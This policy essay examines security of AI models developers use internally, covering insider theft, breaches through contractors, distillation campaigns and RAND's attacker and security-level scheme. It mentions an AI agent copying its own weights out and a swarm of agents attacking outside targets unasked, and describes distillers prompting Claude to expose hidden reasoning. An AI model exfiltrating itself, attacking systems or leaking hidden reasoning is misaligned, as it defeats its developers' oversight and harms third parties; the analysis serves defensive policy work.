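# Preventing espionage and leaks when AI developers use their models internally under regulation

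## Internal deployment and what can be stolen from it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, usually give a new model to their own engineers and researchers first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

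An internally deployed model is worth stealing, and so is the knowledge of how to build it. Governments could require developers to guard both more closely, but the added security would also restrict the researchers who test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous.

### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of the company's own models disclosed a model that it calls only Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff use the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning longer tasks that a model carries out largely by itself.

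Suppose an engineer at the company asks an agent running on Model 2 to find out why a training run keeps stalling. The agent reads the relevant code, runs a few small experiments on the company's chips, writes a fix and submits it for review. Meanwhile, a colleague has a dozen more agents writing practice problems for the next model to train on. This level of access is realistic, since, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a model for automating AI research needs the company's code, its training systems and enough computing power to run experiments.

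Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, an internal test of 449 real research and engineering problems from the company's own work. Mythos 5, the flagship it had already released, scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reported these figures for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and added that Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on a broader index of capability was about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not round out its general skills. He also allows that the company may think it too dangerous to release, or may not want to speed up its competitors. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend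 to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

The gap between internal and public models seems to have grown by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and an argument over whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Anonymous insiders with a stake in that argument are not ideal sources, but public results also suggest that the unreleased models are more powerful. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

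### What else runs inside

Model 2 is a general-purpose model that happens to stay indoors. Other internal models are stranger, and some of them would be worse to lose. An inventory in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, covers most of them:

- Models for internal workflows, which the company never expects to release. Some do AI research and some watch other models for signs of bad behaviour.
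- Helpful-only models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. Staff use them for research and safety testing.
- "Model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to cheat, fake good behaviour or underperform on tests, so that they can study how such behaviour arises.
- Versions tuned for cyber or biology work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber, which goes to vetted outside defenders, has extra hacking skill and fewer restrictions. Developers also train some versions on, say, biological data purely to see how dangerous a released model could become in the wrong hands.

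Keeping track of all these is hard because internal models change quickly, through short-lived variants and experimental alterations. A variant that a small team makes for its own research may never go through a danger assessment. Even Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which the essay cites as a good public example, appears to list variants of a model under the parent model's name. A security rule that covered only named, evaluated models would therefore miss some of the models most worth protecting.

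### Five kinds of loss

"Stealing a model" can mean taking at least five different things: the weights, the algorithmic secrets, access to the running model, its outputs, or knowledge of what it can do. A thief or spy can take any of these, and a careless employee can leak them. Measures that protect one may do nothing to protect another.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes at one or two bytes each. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it would fit on a couple of portable hard drives. Two common proposals are therefore egress limits, which cap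 how much data can leave a computer system in a given time, and two-party approval, which requires at least two people for sensitive actions such as copying weights. A model acting as an agent might also try to copy its own weights out, which some developers now treat as an insider attack.

Nobody can recall stolen weights. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that a company can end misuse through a public service by switching the service off, but cannot end the risk of theft by stopping work on the model. That risk remains for as long as the company keeps the weights.

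Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, code and know-how for training better models. Some are large bodies of code, but others can be stated in a sentence, such as which change to the training recipe worked and which one wasted a month. Egress limits cannot stop an employee from taking what she remembers to a new job, and the company cannot get it back. However, a secret's value probably fades as other people discover the same trick, and the recipient still needs the chips and money to train a model.

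An intruder with a stolen password or contractor's login can use a running model without taking a copy of it. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected partners, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a third-party contractor's access. A company can end this kind of access by cancelling the credentials, whereas it has no way to revoke stolen weights, but it cannot undo what the intruders have already done with the model.

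Legitimate users can also have more access than the company realizes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. About 50,000 contractors used the models without the filters. The cause was a setting for internal use only, which also turned off logging, so ordinary monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

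Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, transfers capability without access to the weights, so the text, code and data that a model produces are also worth stealing. A million answers of a thousand words each come to about six gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the larger estimate above for the weights. Competitors usually collect answers in bulk by posing as customers, which they can't do if the model is kept internal, and Delaney and colleagues expect developers to hold back their best research models partly to avoid helping competitors. But staff use Model 2 to generate data, so Anthropic's servers presumably already hold large collections of its outputs in a form well suited to distillation. Once someone has trained a model on them, the original developer cannot remove the capability, although the copy will usually be weaker than the original.

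The last thing that can be stolen is knowledge of what a model can do, which may fit in one sentence. It gets out through conversation, through the press, as with the article by Mills, or by accident. News of Mythos Preview reached the public in March 2026, earlier than Anthropic intended, because of a misconfigured publishing system. Such news tells competitors that something is possible and spies where to look, and it can't be taken back. Yet it would be odd to treat this purely as a security failure. METR concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection, but argues that developers should still disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly because the public has a right to prepare for them. A security rule that treated every statement about an internal model as a leak would protect the model but leave everyone outside the company less prepared for its dangers.

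### Why researchers take the safeguards off

Capability exploration is a developer's work to find out what a model can do, including tests with safeguards reduced or removed. Those tests cause most of the problems, but testing only the safeguarded model is not enough.

When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, and a tester who had only Fable 5 would learn almost nothing about the cyber abilities of the model behind the filters. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is that model without the filters, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. A thief who stole the weights would have the model without its filters, so the company needs to know what that model can do.

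Biology tests also need a model that doesn't refuse questions, because refusals would hide what it knows. To learn whether Mythos Preview could help people write virology protocols, Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only version and compared them with one group that had the older Opus 4.6 and another that had no AI help.

Researchers usually run the riskier tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. Sandboxes can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached real computer systems because of a configuration error.

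The central question of internal security is how to handle access that is useful for both safety testing and theft. A researcher who can load a helpful-only model, change its training and run it against hard targets is doing work that a developer should want done. Her access also creates an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. The risk exists even if she is loyal, because a spy who takes over her laptop gets her permissions, and so does anyone who finds an access point she left open. Removing those permissions makes the company safer from theft, but may leave a dangerous ability in the model undiscovered.

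### Whether to have rules at all

METR argued early on that safety policies should address internal use, at a time when most of them centred on testing a model before its public release. It objected that this approach treats models like ordinary products. A manufacturer can crash-test a car just before sale because the car hurts nobody until someone drives it. But a powerful model can do harm before the developer releases it, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. Society already expects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to take strong security measures long before any product exists, and METR wanted the same for models that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons.

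Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a company whose models speed up its own research gains most by using them internally, where each improvement helps to produce the next, and has less and less reason to share them. The strongest systems might then be used only inside the company, with little outside scrutiny. The paper recommends, among other measures, tiers of access according to need, a board to oversee internal deployment, and confidential disclosure to selected government agencies. It analyses two dangers: loss of control over a deceptive model and a quiet build-up of power inside one company. Theft is not its main concern, so it supports access controls more directly than defences against spies.

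Stealing an internal model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing the weights of a public one, according to a footnote by Delaney and colleagues, who favour detailed reporting on internal use. That seems right, since a public service normally has to run on more machines, and it is a reason to doubt that internal models need special protection from outside hackers. But an internal model may be more worth stealing, because it may be more capable or have no refusals. For this reason, *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes differential security, a stricter standard for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. The essay puts developers' present defences at about the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not states.

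Anthropic is arguably doing this voluntarily already. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that it had delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage. But this is one company's choice, which it can reverse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside a list of voluntary steps, which suggests that Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough.

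The worry that rules may come too early is harder to dismiss. Stix and colleagues admitted to a "significant information gap" about how companies actually use models internally, and legislators with the same gap could easily write the wrong controls into law. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar argument about timing. He called the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about pacing development, because AI systems were helping to build their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. Much the same facts weaken the case for waiting to regulate internal security, but legislators would still have to decide which controls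 to require, and METR's advice shows how awkward that choice is. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and also to secure the weights before building anything more powerful. A rule that made researchers wait weeks for a helpful-only model would help protect the weights but delay the testing.

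## Recorded thefts, breaches and copying campaigns

Anyone deciding which security controls to require has only a handful of public cases to learn from. In the best documented one, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files from Google to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on software that makes its AI chips run efficiently. The charges concerned trade secrets in the files about the design of those chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI models. The charges did not mention model weights.

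### How Google missed 500 files

Google already did much of what a security rule might demand. According to the US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the company restricted its most sensitive files to staff whose work required them, logged file transfers, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But Ding, whose work required the files, pasted their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him evade immediate detection. An egress limit designed for terabytes of weights would not have stopped him either, because a few thousand pages take up so little space.

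Google did detect an upload that Ding made on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files only as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 files he had uploaded earlier, or the AI start-up he was running in China. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the start-up's chief executive. Its staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first from nineteen months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. By this time Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6.

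The evidence against Ding was in Google's logs all along. Blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts would probably have stopped him, and a full search of his history when Google first questioned him would have exposed him three weeks sooner. Neither measure would hinder model testing much. Two-party approval would have helped only if Google had applied it to ordinary engineering documents, which staff need to open all day.

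In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Officials quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges and said that he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He thought that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage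 by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stood. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Each count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding got one year less a day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction.

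After the August ruling, the former Google engineer's case is better evidence of an employee hoping to start a company with his employer's designs than of Chinese state espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still took nineteen months to find it, and a more competent thief would presumably have gone undetected for longer.

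### Secrets in conversation

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, relies on two anonymous people for this account. Neither they nor OpenAI explained how the company discovered the intrusion.

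OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, but the news did not become public until fifteen months later. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but OpenAI alone made that judgment, and a hacker working for an intelligence service would have good reason to pose as a private individual. A duty to report such breaches would at least have let the FBI check.

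Reporting would not have prevented the theft. The measure most likely to have limited it would have been for OpenAI to confine technical discussions to small groups, so that one compromised account exposed little. Of all the controls that these cases suggest, this one would interfere most with capability exploration, because researchers learn a great deal from reading about each other's work, including their failures. For example, a tester might describe a model's strange behaviour on a company-wide forum, where someone on another team recognises the problem. If the company splits the forum into twenty closed ones, that person may never see the post.

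The breach also led to a dispute about whistleblowing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his security concerns had not led to it. Stricter rules against leaks would give employers another ground for dismissing people who complain about security, so such rules need an exception for warnings to boards and regulators.

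AI companies have also begun to sue over secrets that departing employees may have taken. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying secrets about its Grok models while preparing to join OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. These suits are better evidence that companies fear such theft than that it occurred, because a complaint gives only one side's account and competitors have reasons besides security to sue each other.

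### Anthropic's March and April

Anthropic accidentally leaked its own secrets twice in March 2026. First, a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview. Later that month, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company exposed the source code of Claude Code, its application for programming with Claude. The code shows competitors how Anthropic builds an agent around a model, but it doesn't include the model itself. A check by a second person before anything went public would probably have caught both errors. Many companies already check press releases this way, and it would take researchers almost no effort.

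The April breach was more serious because outsiders used the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), the forum was a Discord chat and one member worked for an outside contractor. The group got in with that member's credentials. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment.

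Four months later, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* described what may be the same breach. According to the report, as summarised by The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose staff write and grade training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models unrelated to their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken weights or customer data.

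The two accounts probably describe one event. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so two weeks of access would end on the day of Bloomberg's article, and both accounts involve contractors and a disclosure from outside. But the journalists described one contractor, from a firm that does evaluation work, whose credentials a group of friends used to get in, whereas Anthropic described a technical flaw and several contractors at labelling firms. If there were two breaches, the controls on contractors' access to the same model failed twice within a month.

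Either way, a contractor's key should give access only to the models their task requires, and someone should check who is using the most dangerous ones. A hacked password is hard to rule out, but two weeks of regular use by unauthorized people ought to be noticeable in the records of a model that so few people are allowed to use.

Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the vendors, and by its own assessment many of them could not have kept out even fairly unskilled attackers. It added that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers need a lot of freedom with a model because they try to make it misbehave so that the developer can fix it. That freedom would also attract a thief to the job. Background checks would slow down hiring, but taking away red-teamers' freedom would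 defeat the purpose of their work.

### Copying by customers

Distillation lets a customer copy much of what a model does without breaking into anything. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

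The companies reach the models through cloud providers, through premium subscriptions that whole teams share, and through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around American developers' geographic restrictions. Anthropic found that the resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also save other people's conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic reported that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

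Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of the campaigns against its models. The daily averages below are calculated from the totals.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
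| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic counted DeepSeek's exchanges over only two weeks, during which they ran at about half Alibaba's average rate, so the totals may exaggerate the difference between the two campaigns.

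The copiers most wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Reasoning makes better training material than the answer alone, and Anthropic tries to hide it. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning into the answer, and Claude did so. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved references to Claude's hidden reasoning and got Claude to restore the full text in a new session. Anthropic detects such campaigns by looking for irregular account activity and tracing it back to a company, because banning accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool, parts of which also carried traffic for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

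Some of this copying also exposed the secrets of the copiers' customers to Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database. The customers presumably didn't know that an American company could read what they sent.

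The counts therefore mix several activities. Some of Moonshot's exchanges served its paying users, Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. All of this probably helped the companies, but the total of 151 million exchanges is not a count of training examples.

### How much does distillation explain?

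Developers routinely distil their own models, training small ones on the outputs of larger ones, and both Anthropic and the three agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. They object to the scale of the copying, the deception and the lack of permission. The agencies add that the copying broke the American developers' terms of use.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. But distillation could also be one of several contributors to their models, alongside the companies' own research and engineering.

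The agencies' argument for their stronger claim is weak. They infer it from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which are mainly evidence of how much the companies wanted the outputs. Measuring how much the outputs helped would require comparing models trained with and without them. Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected were enough for significant gains in areas such as coding and logical reasoning. That makes a large effect plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and its finding doesn't show what Alibaba or DeepSeek could have achieved without the outputs.

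The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but then the dates are wrong. The error doesn't discredit the whole advisory, since Anthropic reports the same kind of activity from its own records, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own.

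### When the model stays inside

A model with no outside customers is hard to distil. Anthropic counted distillation attacks from seven Chinese developers after February 2026, all on models that anyone could sign up to use. It saw none on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. It may have missed some attacks, but this pattern is expected.

Contractors weaken this protection. The 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's platforms had about 133 million exchanges with its models in eleven months, or roughly 2,700 each. The total is nearly as many as in Alibaba's whole campaign. A competitor that had placed a hundred people among them could have collected about 270,000 exchanges, roughly two-thirds of the number Anthropic observed from Xiaomi. There is no sign that anyone tried this. But many vendors did little screening, so a developer that relies on keeping a model internal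 should treat its contractors as outsiders.

Keeping the best models internal for longer may also make theft more attractive, because competitors could distil only older models and stealing the internal model's weights would become the quickest way to catch up. The weights are also more useful than a collection of the model's answers, since whoever has them can generate as much output as they like, with the full reasoning and without anyone watching for suspicious accounts. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a "take and transfer" strategy in which Chinese developers steal an unreleased model and then distil it into smaller, cheaper ones.

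In one campaign, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Closing a route therefore shifts the effort elsewhere, though in this case the staff turned to easier public models rather than to breaking in.

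That seems to be the more likely response for most companies. Distillation takes some fake accounts and a budget, and the usual penalty is a ban, while stealing weights is a serious crime that takes skilled hackers or a willing insider. A state intelligence service already has the hackers and worries less about American courts, so withholding a model probably does more to encourage theft by states than by companies. This supports at least part of the case for differential security, namely that a developer should strengthen the protection of a powerful model's weights when it withdraws the model from the market.

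### Who got in, and who may have

No theft of a frontier developer's weights seems to be publicly known. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for much stronger protection of weights, and such a theft would have been its best example, but it lists only the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic described above. However, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Because Meta was already giving copies to outsiders and LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time, the leak is weak evidence of how well developers guard models they intend to keep to themselves.

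Leaving aside lawsuits and distillation, the recent record from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contains one insider (Ding), one outside hacker who apparently worked alone, two publishing mistakes, and one or possibly two breaches through contractors. The record includes no state hacker. Five or six cases are too few for a meaningful rate, and comparing them is even less reliable because they came to light in different ways. A publishing mistake is public by nature. The Discord group was caught because somebody talked, and the OpenAI breach became known because two people spoke to a newspaper. Google found Ding's main theft only after it heard about his start-up.

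The absence of state hackers from the recorded cases is very weak evidence that they have never copied a model's weights. A state service that did so would try to keep it secret, and would have no reason to boast online or pitch the result to investors. A developer that noticed might also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a breach in 2023. The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies, so the ability is not in doubt.

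The cases are much better evidence about ordinary failures than about state attacks. Insiders, contractors and careless staff have all exposed valuable material at leading developers, and controls that are fairly easy to adopt would have stopped most of these incidents: blocking uploads, limiting what each access key can open, and requiring a second review before publication. A legislator could justify requiring these controls from the public record alone. Controls strong enough to stop a state would burden researchers far more, and because nobody has caught a state carrying out such an attack, the argument for them has to rest on what states are able to do.

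## Expert analysis of attackers and security levels

Policymakers usually judge what states can do by using a scale based on expert opinion. It comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes (OC1 to OC5) and describes five matching levels of defence (SL1 to SL5). The scale is still used. *AI Integrity* (2026), for example, applies the scale's upper levels to protecting models from tampering rather than theft.

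### How RAND got its numbers

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier developers, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers looked for evidence that someone had used each suggested attack in the real world, and found it for the vast majority of the 38. They kept a few attacks without public evidence if most of the experts who commented thought them likely to appear, or if several said such attacks had happened in secret.

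The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and revised the estimates over several rounds and in workshops. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), with each score covering 20 percentage points. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

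### Five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies, on ordinary operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
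| OC5 | The most capable states, on top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

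RAND puts insiders in OC3, even though they have far less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang, because it thinks a company must invest about as much to stop them as to stop a gang. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files, was an OC3 attacker by this definition.

The budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. But an OC4 attacker also has advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The budgets also understate what states can do, because states can reuse hacking tools they have already built at little extra cost.

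### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND sorts the 38 methods, or attack vectors, into nine groups. The table gives the size of each group and the scores for one example from it. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, and an air-gapped network is one with no connection to the outside.

| Group (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
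| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Planting a backdoor in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
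| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving access, works for almost every attacker. The experts gave even an amateur a 40% to 60% chance of success. Getting a spy hired depends much more on who is attacking. A criminal gang (OC3) has at most a 20% chance, an ordinary state operation (OC4) has 40% to 60%, and a top-priority state operation (OC5) has more than 80%. An air-gapped network holds back OC4 attackers about as well as OC3 attackers, and only OC5 attackers are likely to get in. Of all 38 attack vectors, two have the top score of 5 for OC3, nine for OC4 and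 twenty for OC5.

For these figures, the experts assumed an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief one useful step closer to the weights. A thief usually needs several such steps in a row, and a frontier developer with better security should do better than the table suggests, so the figures are not the chance that a developer loses its weights.

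However, each score covers a single operation. If five attackers each have a 20% chance and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A low score is therefore little reassurance to a company that many states want to steal from.

### The five levels

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes them roughly as follows:

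- SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1). The company uses multifactor login, keeps a log of who opens sensitive files, updates its software fairly often and relies mostly on standard security products.
- SL2 should stop most professional opportunists (OC2). The company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and logs every sensitive interaction with them. Guards control the data centres, and outsiders review the defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.
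- SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders (OC3). Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive access requires two-party approval. The company monitors for insider threats, sets traps for intruders and pays an elite outside team to attack it. An intruder has to get through two independent layers of security.
- SL4 should stop most ordinary state operations (OC4). The company isolates the weights, limits in hardware how fast data can leave, and uses chips that protect the weights while the model runs. It bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. There are four independent layers.
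- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). The weights sit on a completely isolated network, nobody gets unsupervised access, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. The company writes its own software or buys it from an extremely reliable source. There are eight independent layers.

RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack vector. A method that works for a criminal gang one time in six scores 1, so by this rule SL3 would not require a defence against it. The researchers adjusted the lists after talking to experts, but a gang could still steal the weights of a company at SL3 this way.

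A single gap can also defeat the other protections. If someone leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal it without getting through the eight layers around the main copy. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a regulator who wanted to require SL3 would first have to turn the lists into requirements that an inspector could check.

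### The step from SL3 to SL4

Eight of the vectors score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4. They include getting a spy hired, slipping past guards and reading secrets from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The score for having a large stock of zero-days also rises, from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4. An attacker with such a stock can break one piece of security software after another, which is why RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points from SL4 upwards.

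The company also has to shrink the parts of its systems that an attacker could reach until its staff can check what remains, often by hand. According to RAND, this requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. One item on the SL4 list is to prioritize preventing leaks over the company's other goals, which presumably include finding out what its models can do.

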